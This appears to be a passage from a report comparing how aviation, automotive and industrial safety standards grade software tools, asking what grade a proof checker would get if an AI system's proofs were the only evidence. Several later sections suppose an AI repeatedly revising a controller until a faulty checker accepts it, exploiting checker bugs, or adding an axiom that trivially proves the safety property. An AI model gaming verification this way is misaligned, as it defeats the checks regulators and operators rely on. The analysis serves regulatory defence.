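To find potential failures, the team can go through the tool's functions (reading files, transforming them, writing them) and ask how each could go wrong. Or it can apply guide words such as "too many", "too few" and "wrong" to each part of the tool's output. Wildmoser and colleagues found that the first approach took significantly more effort and tended to produce many versions of the same failure. For example, it listed file corruption during reading and during writing separately, though the check with Diff is the same for both. The longer list from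 the first approach was more useful when a tool needed qualifying, because the team could use it to decide what to test.

The grade then follows mechanically. For each failure *f*, the team takes the best of its measures *m*, and for each use *u*, it takes the worst of the failures:

TD(*u*) = max<sub>*f*</sub> min<sub>*m*</sub> TD(*f*, *m*)

A failure that no measure would prevent or detect counts as TD3. The team looks up the TCL for each use in the standard's table, and the tool gets the highest one, so a single neglected failure can put it in TCL3.

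### A compiler, one error at a time

Suppose a team writes the program for an ASIL D brake controller in C. A compiler turns the program into the machine code that runs in the car. The compiler could introduce an error into that code, so its impact is TI2.

If the team reviews only the C code, nothing would reveal a faulty translation by the compiler, so the compiler is rated TD3 and TCL3. The highly recommended methods are validating the compiler and developing it to a safety standard.

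In *ISO 26262 - Tool Chain Analysis Reduces Tool Qualification Costs*, a companion to the SAFECOMP paper, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues examine a process for thoroughly testing a compiled program and find errors that the tests would miss. The TD ratings below are illustrative.

The compiler may mistranslate the controller's own code. The tests will very likely expose such an error because they compare the program's outputs with reference values, so TD1 is reasonable.

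The compiler may instead mistranslate the test program, which is the extra code that supplies inputs and compares results. A test that should fail could then pass. The tests cannot guard against faults in their own code, so this error is TD3. Slotosch and colleagues suggest repeating the tests with a different compiler at least once before release. The two compilers must be independent, but commercial compilers sometimes share the component that reads the source code.

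The compiler may run with the wrong options. If the test build and the release build use different options, the team has tested a different program from the one in the car, and the tests won't reveal the difference. The team can catch this error with little effort by logging every call to the compiler and having somebody inspect the log.

Finally, the compiler may make a mistake in machine code that no test reaches. Bagnara shows how this happens with a C function that contains one short loop. A single call with the input 1 exercises every line, and also every machine instruction if the compiler does not optimise. With heavy optimisation, the compiler adds separate code that processes four values at a time for larger inputs, and the call never runs it. Bagnara reports that tests that reach 100 per cent MC/DC on the source code may reach only 50 to 80 per cent on the machine code. A team could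 claim at most TD2 here unless it turns optimisation off or adds tests for the missing paths.

With the tests alone, the worst rating is TD3, so the compiler is still TCL3. With all the extra measures, it drops to TCL1 and needs no qualification. Listing fewer errors can also lead to a less demanding grade. ZVEI reaches TCL1 for its code generator more easily because it lists only one failure, an incorrect translation.

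### From eleven tools to one

Slotosch and colleagues applied the method to 37 tools that a real project used to develop automotive software, and identified 136 uses of them. The developers who used the tools then reviewed the list of errors and measures, rejecting some and adding others. With only the checks already in the process, 11 tools were TCL2 or TCL3. The team then added more checks, most of them "quick wins" like inspecting the log file. Ten of the 11 tools dropped to TCL1, leaving one at TCL2.

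The analysis took between half a day and five days per tool, with an average of two. Slotosch and colleagues also used a ready-made classification from the literature to grade 25 of the tools within an hour, but this left 12 needing qualification. At an assumed ten days each, qualifying those 12 would take 120 days, compared with 60 days to analyse the same 25 tools in detail and qualify one.

The saving depends heavily on the assumed ten days, though Slotosch and colleagues note that qualifying a tool without a ready-made kit could take much longer. The calculation also omits the cost of carrying out the added checks in every later release. They acknowledge that a qualified tool can save money by making such checks unnecessary. Most of them worked for Validas, which developed the software for the analysis.

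### Who decides what counts as high confidence

Ten tools needed no qualification because people judged that certain checks would catch their errors. The definitions of TD1 and TD2 give no failure rate or other number to separate "high" confidence from "medium", and a team that settles on "high" saves the whole cost of qualification. Siemens calls the rating subjective and considers TD1 hard for a vendor to justify. Bagnara is harsher about certifying a tool as usable up to ASIL D because "TCL1 can be reached". Nearly any tool can reach TCL1 if the customer checks its output thoroughly enough, so the certificate gives almost no information about the tool. He predicts that expert witnesses would demolish such a claim in court within 30 seconds.

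The usual reply is that someone else reviews the judgement. Bagnara includes a confirmation review by an independent party in the last step of the process. But the contents list of clause 11 in the 2018 edition has no separate heading for this review, so a regulator who borrowed the clause would do well to require it explicitly.

A reviewer can check the claims in a written evaluation much more easily than notice a failure that nobody listed. If the team claims that one tool catches another's errors, the reviewer can check whether the catching tool ever receives the other's output, and the Validas software tests for this automatically. The reviewer can also find out whether people really inspect the log files. But Wildmoser and colleagues concede that a team usually cannot tell whether its list of failures is complete, and that without a systematic method the result depends largely on the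 analyst's experience and "biased view". They left for future research whether different people applying their method would get the same results.

Confirmation reviews make a careless or dishonest TD1 rating harder to defend, but the rating is still a judgment. DO-330 leaves less room for argument, because a team that wants a lighter grade has to keep a check or give up a claim. An AI regulator that adopted the ISO 26262 scheme would invite developers to argue that their own procedures would catch a proof checker's mistakes.

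### The third edition

The 2018 edition is still in force. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) treats it as the baseline for production vehicles and ISO/PAS 8800 as its extension to AI components.

ISO is preparing a third edition. On 14 October 2026 it opened a 12-week ballot on the draft of Part 8, which runs until early January 2027 (ISO, 2026). The consultancy Omnex, in its *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), expected publication in the second quarter of 2028, but it did not expect this ballot until late 2027, so the standard may be published sooner.

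The draft's scope still includes "confidence in the use of software tools", worded as in 2018, and ISO's public summary announces no change to clause 11. Outsiders have predicted changes elsewhere. In *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), UL expected the new edition to adapt Part 6, on software, to machine learning, and Omnex lists gaps such as the validation of neural networks and the handover of control between car and driver. Until ISO publishes the new text, teams must grade their tools by the 2018 rules.

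## IEC 61508: grading a tool by what it produces

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 for cars, but IEC 61508 grades tools more simply. A tool's class depends only on how its output can affect the finished program, not on the product's risk or on whether the team would catch the tool's errors.

### Three classes of tool

The classes apply to off-line support tools, which engineers use while developing software and which do not run in the finished safety system. Part 4 of the standard defines three classes, and EL-Sayed gives examples of each:

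- T1 tools produce nothing that can contribute, directly or indirectly, to the executable code. A text editor is T1.
- T2 tools help to test or verify the design or the code. Their errors can hide a defect but cannot directly create one in the executable code. A static analyser is T2.
- T3 tools produce output that can contribute, directly or indirectly, to the executable code. An optimising compiler is T3.

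(The text editor is an odd example, since programmers write source code in it. Presumably it counts as T1 because it only records what they type.)

The split between T2 and T3 resembles DO-178B's old split between verification tools and development tools. ISO 26262 gives both kinds the same impact rating, TI2.

Theorem provers normally belong in T2, along with static analysers. A proof describes the code without becoming part of it, so a prover that accepts a false proof hides an existing defect. Railway engineers use almost identical definitions and class ProB, a formal validation tool, as T2. *Who watches the watchers* (Bendisposto, Krings and Leuschel, 2014) reports that engineers first used ProB to complement proofs and later, for certain applications, to replace them. The definition puts it in T2 in either role. A prover that also generates program code is being used as a T3 tool if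 the team puts that code into the product.

EL-Sayed objects that class T1 exempts some tools whose errors matter. A program for managing requirements is T1, so nobody has to qualify it, analyse its risks or guard against its errors. But if it loses the requirement that a chemical plant's shutdown system close a valve when the pressure passes a limit, the programmers will not write that function and the testers will not check for it. A program that stores a formal specification would likewise be T1, although a sound prover given a corrupted specification could prove the wrong statement.

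### What clause 7.4.4 requires

The requirements for tools are in clause 7.4.4 of Part 3, which covers software. The 61508 Association (2024), a British industry group, publishes a template that takes assessors through the clause and suggests what evidence to look for.

The team must choose its tools as a coherent set and justify the choice. Under the template, the tools should pass their output to one another automatically, because people make mistakes when they transfer data by hand. There should also be evidence that the tools work together, such as a check of the build scripts.

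Every T2 or T3 tool needs a specification or manual that clearly defines its behaviour and any constraints on its use. The team must then assess how far it relies on the tool and how the tool could fail in ways that affect the executable software. Where it finds such a failure, it must take "appropriate mitigation measures". LDRA's *Test tool qualification for functional safety*, a 2021 paper from a vendor of analysis tools, complains that the standard includes no further detail about these measures. The template suggests four:

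- listing the tool's known bugs and how to avoid them
- restricting which of its functions people may use
- checking its output
- using a different tool for the same purpose

Under ISO 26262, checking a tool's output can lower its grade. Here it counts as mitigation, and the class stays the same.

The assessment must also cover any tests that the team drops because of a tool. The template lets a team that uses formal proofs run fewer tests of a software module, to the extent that the proofs can replace particular test cases. The team must still test properties such as performance. In aviation, dropping tests on level A or B software would raise the proof tool from TQL-5 to TQL-4. Under IEC 61508 the tool stays at T2, so the extra reliance on it will be visible only if the assessment's writers mention it.

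T3 tools need more. The team must have evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or manual. This can combine a history of successful use, in similar environments and for similar applications, with validation of the tool. If the history concerns only earlier versions, the team must rely more on validation. According to the template, the validation records must contain:

- a chronological account of the work
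- the versions of the tool and its manual
- the functions the team validated
- the test cases and their results, with reasons for any failures
- an analysis of differences between expected and actual results

The tests should reflect how the team will use the tool. If the product uses many pointers, which are variables that hold memory addresses, the team could test its compiler on automatically generated programs full of pointers. For a new compiler version, the template suggests rebuilding the previous release of the product with the new compiler, repeating all the tests, and comparing the results with those from the old compiler. This is a good way to find new faults, but it may miss a fault that both compiler versions share, because the results may be identical.

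Code generators have extra requirements. The team must validate a generator using models at least as large and varied as those in the product, and must first show that the models themselves are valid.

If the team cannot show that a T3 tool conforms to its specification, it may still use the tool if it has effective measures to control failures that the tool's faults cause in the finished system. For the shutdown system, the team might compile the program with two unrelated compilers, run both versions in the plant and close the valve if either one calls for it, so that the protection works after a compiler's error has reached the product.

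The remaining requirements concern versions. A configuration baseline is the recorded set of files that make up one version of the software. When a T2 or T3 tool generates something in the baseline, the team must record the tool, its version, the items it produced, and the options and scripts used. The team must always be able to reconstruct an old baseline. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the edition in force, also requires configuration management for every tool that engineers use to create or test the software, including T1 tools.

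The team must also qualify each new version of a tool. It may reuse earlier evidence if the changes will not affect compatibility with the other tools and the new version is unlikely to contain new faults. According to the template, nobody can assume that the second condition holds for a complex tool such as a compiler.

The clause does not require evidence that a T2 tool does what its manual says. A team could therefore use a theorem prover without validating it, unless the team's own assessment showed that validation was needed. Assessors who follow the template will expect somewhat more, because it calls for every off-line tool to have either a record of reliable use or a certificate for safety work, such as those TÜV companies issue.

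### The same evidence at every risk level

The requirements of clause 7.4.4 do not get stricter as the product gets more dangerous, which EL-Sayed considers a deficiency. A compiler is T3 whether it compiles SIL 1 or SIL 4 software, although the target failure rate at SIL 4 is a thousand times lower. ISO 26262 at least lets the ASIL influence the choice of qualification method.

Other parts of IEC 61508 do depend on the SIL. For example, the standard highly recommends a restricted subset of the programming language at SIL 3 and SIL 4. At SIL 4, the 61508 Association's template also calls for a formal method for specifying the safety function. Theorem provers are therefore likely to matter most at SIL 4, yet clause 7.4.4 requires no more evidence about them there than at SIL 1.

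Clause 7.4.4.5 of IEC 61508 requires an assessment of possible failures for T2 and T3 tools. EL-Sayed's claim that the standard does not require a risk assessment of tools is therefore true only of T1. A better criticism is that the standard gives little guidance on how to do the assessment or how much evidence is enough. In the 2010 edition, clause 7.4.4 takes up about three pages, while DO-330 is a separate document with up to 76 objectives for a single tool.

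The evidence offered under IEC 61508 can be thin. In a worked example from EL-Sayed's presentation, a table of techniques for a SIL 2 product includes a row on increased confidence from use. The entry describes the compiler and its associated tools as "highly regarded in the industry" and says the developers have used them successfully on many projects. ISO 26262 would require usage data and error records for the same argument. An assessor working to IEC 61508 could reject the entry, but the clause gives little guidance on how much more evidence to demand.

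LDRA recommends filling this gap with the qualification process from either DO-330 or ISO 26262. It sells support packs for both, but the advice is sensible because DO-330 is also meant for other industries.

One advantage of the simple classes for a regulator is that a developer cannot use its own checks to argue for a lighter class, as it can under ISO 26262. A compiler is T3 however good those checks are. A regulator could keep classes like these and take the rules of evidence from DO-330.

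### The railway version

EN 50128, a standard for railway control software that EN 50716 has since replaced, also derives from IEC 61508 and has the same three tool classes. Under it, teams must justify their choice of T2 and T3 tools by identifying the failures that could get into the tools' output and the measures against them. LDRA finds no further detail in this standard either.

ProB's developers hope engineers will eventually be able to use it as a T3 tool too. Bendisposto and colleagues say this would require a second toolchain. ProB is written in the programming language Prolog, and *Making ProB compatible with SWI-Prolog* (2022) proposes running it on two independent implementations of that language. Engineers could safely use a result only if the two outputs matched.

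### What the next edition changes

The third edition of IEC 61508 is close to publication. Voting on the final text of Part 3 closed on 13 November 2026, according to the standard's publisher, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2026). The text was still officially in development in mid-November. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page, and the 2010 edition applies until then.

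The biggest change for tools is a new mandatory annex, Annex H, on confidence in off-line support tools. In the draft that IEC (2025) circulated for a vote, it runs to about 13 pages and separates tools built on demand from tools bought off the shelf. The draft's contents list includes tables for the grading scheme that EL-Sayed described in November 2024, though IEC may have changed individual entries since EL-Sayed's description.

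Under this scheme, the team first gives the tool an impact class. TIC3 tools transform or generate something and can introduce errors into a safety function. TIC2 tools look for errors and can miss them. TIC1 tools make errors whose impact is negligible compared with that of human errors, and they need no qualification.

Next comes error detection, rated by where a mistake would come to light. The rating is TD1 if people or other tools would detect it in the tool's direct input or output, TD2 if they would detect it in data derived from these, and TD3 if neither kind of detection is in place. The team also rates the tool's functional safety impact (FSI) from 1 to 4, a scale that appears to follow the four SILs. The three ratings together determine the minimum level of "tool usage for safety" (TUS) that the tool must reach:

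| What the tool could do | FSI | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss an error (TIC2) | 1 or 2 | None | TUS-1 | TUS-1 |
| Miss an error (TIC2) | 3 | TUS-1 | TUS-2 | TUS-2 |
| Miss an error (TIC2) | 4 | TUS-1 | TUS-2 | TUS-3 |
| Insert an error (TIC3) | 1 | None | TUS-1 | TUS-1 |
| Insert an error (TIC3) | 2 | None | TUS-1 | TUS-2 |
| Insert an error (TIC3) | 3 | TUS-1 | TUS-2 | TUS-3 |
| Insert an error (TIC3) | 4 | TUS-1 | TUS-3 | TUS-4 |

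At the highest impact, a code generator needs TUS-4 and a static analyser needs TUS-3 if nobody would detect their errors. Both drop to TUS-1 if the team detects errors directly in the tools' output.

The recommended evidence increases with the level. At TUS-1, the draft highly recommends only user documentation and a usage plan that includes the tool's classification. TUS-2 adds an assessment of the tool in its intended setting, configuration management, a history of use, and a process for managing known problems. At TUS-3, the developer's specification of the tool and its verification become highly recommended, while the history of use drops to recommended. TUS-4 adds the tool's internal architecture, the design of its modules, and tests with measured coverage.

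The new scheme combines ideas from the other two standards. As in aviation, a tool's inserting an error counts as worse than its missing one, and the product's risk affects the grade. As in ISO 26262, the grade can be lower if the tool's errors would be detected elsewhere in the process. ISO 26262 defines its detection ratings by "high" or "medium" confidence, whereas a reviewer of the new ratings can ask where in the process the detection takes place. Someone must still judge whether that detection would find the errors.

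The third edition also clarifies the requirements on formal methods and refers to a 2024 specification on mathematical and logical techniques for establishing exact properties of software (IEC, 2024). It offers much less on AI, which the summary of the new Part 1 (IEC, 2026) mentions as a "software technology class" but leaves largely to external guidance. The standard also sets no requirements on malicious action beyond those in the hazard and risk analysis. A regulator who expects AI systems to search for faults in a proof checker would need to find requirements on malicious action elsewhere.

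## What grade a proof checker would receive

Suppose an AI system writes a controller for two valves that must never be open together. Such valves could be in an aircraft's fuel system, a fuel-cell car or a chemical plant, so the example fits all three standards. The developer submits the controller with a formal specification, which forbids any command to open one valve while the other is open, and a proof that the controller meets it. A proof checker accepts the proof. Nobody tests or reviews the controller for this property, so the checker's acceptance is the only evidence for it. If opening both valves could kill many people, the controller belongs at level A in the aircraft, ASIL D in the car or SIL 4 in the plant.

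### One checker, three schemes

In aviation the checker needs qualifying, because it automates a verification task and nobody verifies its verdict. The yes-or-no verdict never becomes part of the airborne software, so criterion 1 does not apply. Here the applicant has used the verdict to justify dropping the tests that DO-178C expects, so criterion 2 applies and the checker needs TQL-4. If the applicant still ran those tests, criterion 3 would apply and TQL-5 would be enough.

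Criterion 2 applies only if there is another process that the team can drop. Aviation always has one, because DO-178C prescribes it. An AI law that demanded only a proof would prescribe no tests, so developers would have nothing to drop. Read literally, the criteria would then put the checker under criterion 3, at TQL-5, even though nothing else would catch its mistakes. This is an inference from the wording, and an aviation authority might well reject it. A regulator who copied section 12.2 of DO-178C into an AI rule would still need to close this gap.

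Under ISO 26262 the checker's impact is TI2, because it could leave an error undetected. In this example nothing happens after the checker accepts a proof, so its detection rating is TD3 and the checker is TCL3. A team that also ran extensive simulations of the valves might argue for TD2, and therefore TCL2. ISO 26262 can therefore be the stricter standard for a proof tool, as participants at a 2015 seminar noticed. According to Schloss Dagstuhl's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools* (2015), this happens because some schemes outside aviation don't specifically address formal methods.

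Under IEC 61508 the checker is T2, like theorem provers in general, whether or not the team keeps other tests. The draft third edition would treat a checker used alongside other tests differently from one used without them.

| Scheme, at the highest product risk | If other checks might catch a wrong acceptance | If the proof is the only evidence | Main demands in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
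| DO-178C and DO-330 | Criterion 3, TQL-5 | Criterion 2, TQL-4 | 38 objectives, none of which requires a review of the checker's source code |
| ISO 26262 | TI2 with TD1 or TD2, so TCL1 or TCL2 | TI2 with TD3, so TCL3 | Validation or development to a safety standard, both highly recommended |
| IEC 61508, 2010 edition | T2 | T2 | A specification or manual, and an assessment of reliance and possible failures |
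| IEC 61508, draft third edition | TUS-1 or TUS-2 | TUS-3 | A specification of the checker and its verification, both highly recommended |

Lawford graded a real tool, the Tabular Expression Toolbox, under the three current schemes. The toolbox checks that a table of software requirements covers every possible input and never prescribes two outcomes for the same one. It runs each check with two different provers. For the most critical software, Lawford grades this use TQL-5 under DO-330, T2 under IEC 61508 and TCL2 under ISO 26262, but is unsure of the detection rating. The toolbox can also generate code, which Lawford grades TQL-1, T3 and TCL1. Code generation therefore needs the most evidence in aviation and none under ISO 26262, where Lawford assumes that a typical process would catch the generator's errors.

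Even TQL-4 is a modest grade for a checker that nothing else backs up. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the argument implicit in each DO-330 level. At TQL-5, the argument rests on the user's requirements and tests. The TQL-4 argument adds that the tool's algorithms are accurate and that the tests cover all of the developer's more detailed requirements.

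In the earlier example, the programmer forgot to make the checker check the second premise of an induction. That checker accepts every valid proof, so tests will expose the fault only if one of them contains an induction that is invalid because of its second premise. At TQL-4 somebody should write that test, because the detailed requirements must describe the induction rule. At TQL-5 the fault will be found only if the user happens to think of that test.

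### Why verification tools get light grades

The light grades rest on the premises that a verification tool cannot put an error into the product and that other activities remain to catch the errors it misses. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) relies on the first premise. It says that most tools are TQL-5 and that these tools can miss a problem but cannot directly introduce an error. Pothon expresses the second premise by describing verification as a series of filters.

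A calculation with invented figures shows how much the risk depends on whatever else could catch a fault. Let *p* be the chance that a design contains a dangerous fault, *m* the chance that the checker misses it, and *r* the chance that everything else misses it too. If the three are independent, a dangerous fault reaches operation with probability *p* × *m* × *r*. If each is one in a hundred, the risk is one in a million. If proof replaces all the other evidence, *r* becomes 1, and the risk with the same checker rises to one in ten thousand.

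In aviation, proof has replaced only part of the testing. Moy (2017), in *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, reports that Airbus used a prover called Caveat in 2002 to verify low-level requirements on the A380 airliner instead of running unit tests. Moy also describes a process for SPARK, a language and toolset for proving programs correct. Programmers give each function a contract, a formal statement of what the function must do, and SPARK tries to prove that the code fulfils it. These proofs replace the unit tests, but the team still runs integration tests on the assembled software, once with the program checking its own contracts and once without, and compares the outputs. This is meant to catch errors introduced by the compiler, but it might also expose a contract that SPARK had wrongly accepted.

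Joyce's *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), which discusses a draft of DO-333, says that some testing is always necessary, however comprehensive the proofs. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* gives transient hardware faults and badly handled interrupts as examples of what tests must still cover. So the committee set the light grades for a setting where other evidence always exists. Half the case for those grades depends on that evidence, and a law that accepted proof alone would remove it.

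Tests may not add much for a property like the one in the valve example, though. If the controller opens both valves only for one rare combination of sensor readings, a million tests could miss it, which is why people want a proof. *r* is then close to 1 even if the team keeps its tests, so TQL-5 looks too light in that case too.

The premise that a checker cannot insert an error is true under the definitions, since the checker writes no code. It is weaker when an AI system revises a rejected controller and its proof until the checker accepts them. The first version to pass goes into the plant. If that version passes because of a fault in the checker, the AI wrote the error, but the fault is the reason it reached the plant. A sound checker would have rejected that version, and the AI would have gone on to another.

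If the AI submits *n* faulty versions, and each has an independent chance *m* of wrongly passing, then at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *m* is 1 per cent, a hundred faulty versions have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Real checkers' errors aren't independent, because a checker gives the same wrong answer every time a proof triggers its fault. The danger therefore depends on how widely the AI searches and whether it learns from rejections. The kernel fault that Lean's developers repaired in July 2026 required a program written to exploit it, and an ordinary search might never have found it.

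Human engineers also revise code until an analyser reports no more errors, but they make far fewer attempts, and they usually understand the valves well enough to notice when a change makes no sense. None of the three aviation criteria depends on the number of attempts. Criterion 2 comes closest, because it also covers a tool whose output justifies dropping *development* work that could affect the software, but it leads to TQL-4 at most. This argument, too, is reasoning from the definitions.

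### What DO-333 requires of a formal proof

DO-333, the formal methods supplement, applies when an aviation team uses formal analysis in place of some other verification and wants credit for it. The team must use a notation whose syntax and meaning are mathematically exact, justify the soundness of each method of analysis, and describe and justify every assumption. The valve specification therefore could not be written in ordinary English. The assumptions might include how long a valve takes to close after a command, in which case a stuck valve would violate them and the proof would no longer guarantee anything about the plant.

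The team must also show that its formal model is a "conservative representation", meaning that whatever is true of the model is true of the real thing. Joyce illustrates this with a power supply. Input *x* turns the power on and *z* turns it off, but *y* can also turn it on. If an engineer leaves *y* out of the model, a prover can correctly derive that the power stays off after *z* until the next *x*. This is false of the real power supply, and a maintenance worker who relied on it could be electrocuted. A conservative model without *y* would allow the power to come on at any time. AbsInt quotes DO-333's warning that proofs give assurance "only for those aspects that are formalized in the formal model".

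When proof replaces all the unit tests of a component, the team no longer has to measure structural coverage, but it must meet other objectives, such as showing that the requirements are complete and that the code contains no unintended data flows. A proof about the two valves gives no assurance about anything else the controller does. Joyce worried that formal methods were not commonly used to detect unintended functions, and that teams without a practical way to do so might have to run almost as many tests as before.

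*Are You Qualified For This Position?* (Cofer, 2015) stresses that DO-333's soundness requirement applies to the underlying method, not to the tool, and that the typical evidence is a set of peer-reviewed papers. For example, induction is a sound method, as any logic textbook will show, but a checker that uses it is unsound if it fails to test one of the premises. DO-333 leaves that problem to tool qualification, where at TQL-5 the user tests the checker from outside. A team could therefore satisfy both DO-333 and DO-330 without anyone examining whether the program implements the method correctly.

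Even the method can be hard to justify. The Dagstuhl organisers, Cofer among them, note that a method may be sound for one type of problem and unsound for another, and that avionics developers cannot realistically show that it is sound for theirs without expert help. Joyce points out that soundness also depends on any axioms people add to the logic. If the AI added the axiom that the valves are never open together, it could prove the safety property in one line. The checker would correctly accept that proof under its rules, so somebody has to read the list of axioms.

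Moy wrote in February 2017, five years after the supplement's adoption, that no avionics project had yet acknowledged using it.

### The dispute over criterion 2

Cofer, then at the avionics company Rockwell Collins, gave that talk in May 2015. It included the table of aviation tool levels, with "WTF?" written next to criterion 2. Lawford, of McMaster University, reused the table in *Tools, Evidence, Arguments & Standards* and credited it to Cofer, but replaced the comment with two question marks.

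The rest of Cofer's talk suggests what the objection was, though neither set of slides states it. Cofer argues that researchers who build formal tools think the standard of evidence for qualification is much higher than it is, and that the community should not discourage the use of these tools by raising it. Criterion 2 raises that standard just when a proof tool becomes most valuable to its user, because the user can stop running the unit tests. Lawford similarly aimed to show academic developers that qualifying a formal tool "might not be that hard". The Dagstuhl summary warns that holding formal tools to a higher standard than other tools could do more harm than good if it made qualification needlessly expensive.

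The committee answers in an appendix to DO-330, which explains the three criteria and uses a proof tool as an example. In Pothon's account of the reasoning, TQL-4 is the minimum for trusting a tool that replaces another filter, and the purpose "is not to prevent the use of this kind of tool". Both sides of the dispute had worked on the same revision. Joyce lists Cofer and Hervé Delseny of Airbus, who reviewed Pothon's paper, as members of the subgroup that drafted DO-333.

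If a law required only a proof, the committee's argument would be stronger than Cofer's. His concern about cost is reasonable for a tool that works alongside tests and reviews, where expensive qualification may drive engineers back to less reliable manual work. But if removing one filter justifies moving from TQL-5 to TQL-4, removing all of them should justify a larger step, and the table has none for a verification tool. Under section 12.2 of DO-178C, the aim of qualification is to provide confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the processes the tool replaces. That aim is hard to reconcile with setting 14 or 38 objectives for a checker that replaces every other kind of evidence, when Cofer counts 71 for the level A software itself.

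### Possible repairs and what they cost

A regulator could keep the three criteria and require a higher level when a proof is the only evidence. At TQL-3, the developer would have to write low-level requirements for the checker, and someone would have to verify the source code against them. This verification would expose the faulty induction rule, because a reviewer who compares the code with a requirement to test both premises would see that one test is missing. Structural coverage cannot reveal a check that the programmer never wrote.

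Qualifying a tool at TQL-3 takes considerable work, since that level has nearly twice as many objectives as TQL-4. It also requires records from the tool's developer. Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, notes that a user of a commercial tool may be unable to get these records even for TQL-4, and a prover that volunteers have built over many years may never have had them. Cofer adds that the evidence DO-330 requires is poorly matched to the best ways of showing that a formal tool is correct. A small checker would reduce the work. Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, studied the feasibility of qualifying one in place of a whole model checker.

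Alternatively, the law could require other evidence alongside every proof. This would restore the other filters, and aviation already works this way in practice, but the developer would pay for both kinds of evidence. According to AbsInt, if a team uses any low-level testing to verify a component's low-level requirements, the whole component becomes subject to structural coverage analysis. A neural network could easily pass that analysis, but passing would show little, because almost any input runs nearly all of its code. Developers might also add a few token simulations to satisfy the rule. To prevent this, the law would have to require evidence that could catch a fault the checker missed. For the valves, that could be a mechanical interlock that stops the second valve from opening, but few of the dangers that people fear from advanced AI are simple enough for an interlock.

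The regulator could also write a new criterion. It might cover any tool whose verdicts are the only evidence for a safety property or guide an automated search for a design. Such tools might then get the levels that criterion 1 now assigns to code generators. DO-330 allows for this, and the main drawback is the time it would take. Holloway and Graydon record that the committee behind DO-178C and its companions first met in March 2005 and finished in November 2011, and that regulators recognised the documents only in 2013. A new criterion would also have no precedents, and developers would dispute what counts as the "only" evidence.

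A new criterion still suits an AI law best, because neither of the other repairs deals with an AI that keeps trying until something passes. More tests would not necessarily help, since the AI could search for designs that pass the tests as well. A regulator who found the criterion 1 levels too expensive could set the minimum at TQL-3, the lowest level at which anyone has to examine the checker's source code.

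## Qualifying the whole prover or only a small checker

The more source code a proof tool has, the harder it generally is to examine. Some provers have hundreds of thousands of lines, but a program that only checks their results can be a small fraction of that size. Engineers have qualified whole formal tools for an airliner and a nuclear plant, and researchers working for NASA have studied the cheaper option of qualifying only the checker.

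### Alt-Ergo on the Airbus A350

Airbus began moving formal verification tools into its software teams in 2001. For the A350 airliner, it used the prover Alt-Ergo to help verify C code. Alt-Ergo is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a formula containing arithmetic and other kinds of data can be true. To prove that a claim follows from some assumptions, the user has the solver search for a case where the assumptions hold and the claim is false. If the solver reports that none exists, the claim follows.

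*Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools* (Tinelli, 2015) describes how the Alt-Ergo solver went through qualification. Alt-Ergo was an unusually good candidate because it had only about 10,000 lines of code, written in a style close to its mathematical description, and its core had already been proved correct in the Coq theorem prover.

The French research institute Inria prepared the qualification package. It contained a 65-page description of the qualified modules and their rules of inference, and each section stated precisely what the tool had to do. About 600 tests checked these requirements. The package covered basic logic, equality, quantifiers, types and arithmetic. The qualified version of Alt-Ergo had every other feature switched off, including reasoning about arrays and records.

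The work took two to three person-months. According to Tinelli, one difficulty was identifying inference rules and requirements that covered the whole tool. The exercise also led the developers to review all their code and improve some of it.

This is little work by the standards of safety engineering, and the package went further than TQL-5, which requires no evidence about the tool's internals. But the package covered only version 0.94, and Tinelli notes that the work must be redone for any future version. If each release took the same effort, a prover released monthly would keep two or three people busy full time.

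Tinelli considers traditional qualification infeasible for the major solvers, which he puts at 100,000 to 250,000 lines of heavily optimised C or C++. He also reports that people still find bugs in mature solvers.

### Two studies for NASA

Few formal tools had gone through qualification, so NASA's Langley Research Center, encouraged by the FAA, funded two studies of whether qualifying them was feasible. The studies ran from 2014 to 2016, and both teams simulated qualifying real tools under DO-330.

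Rockwell Collins led a study with the University of Iowa that focused mainly on Kind 2, a model checker, which tries to establish whether every state a system can reach satisfies some property. Wagner and colleagues report that the team surveyed existing formal tools, identified obstacles to qualifying them and proposed ways around those obstacles. The team then wrote a qualification package for Kind 2 itself. As a second approach, it had Kind 2 produce a proof certificate for each result, so that only the program that checked the certificates would need qualifying.

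Some of the obstacles are in the tools. Tinelli, who took part in the study, points out that Kind 2 runs several search methods at once, has complex and heavily optimised code, and relies on large external SMT solvers. Qualifying Kind 2 as a whole means dealing with those solvers too. Other obstacles concern the tools' prospective users. The organisers of the 2015 Dagstuhl seminar, two of whom worked on the study, observed that most avionics developers do not know which formal tools suit which problems, and that practising engineers do not understand soundness well, although DO-333 requires applicants to justify it.

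Kestrel Technology led the other study, with Honeywell and the research company SIFT. *Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Strategy Final Report*, by Bush, Oglesby and colleagues, divides the study into three tasks. The team assessed soundness problems in three categories of formal tool, simulated the qualification of two tool sets, and investigated how to reduce the risk of chaining several formal tools.

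The two tool sets were Java PathFinder, a model checker, and CodeHawk, an abstract interpretation engine. A tool like CodeHawk computes a simpler description that covers all possible runs of a program, rather than following each one. For example, it may compute that a variable lies between 0 and 12 when it actually stays between 0 and 10. The description may lead to false alarms, but if it covers every run, the tool cannot miss an error. A model checker can miss one if it stops before covering all the reachable states. Evidence of soundness therefore has to address different weaknesses in the two kinds of tool.

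NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* offers the case studies as an aid to applicants and certification authorities. The Rockwell Collins team concluded that it was feasible to check certificates instead of qualifying the model checker. A simulated qualification is limited evidence. It shows that competent people can write the required documents, but no authority had to accept them for a real aircraft.

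### CompCert: proving the tool correct

Tests and descriptions are the usual evidence for a tool. AdaCore's *Research Corner Focused Certification of SPARK in Coq* contrasts them with the academic approach, which is to prove mathematically that the tool meets its specification. AdaCore calls this approach "very costly" and gives the C compiler CompCert as an example.

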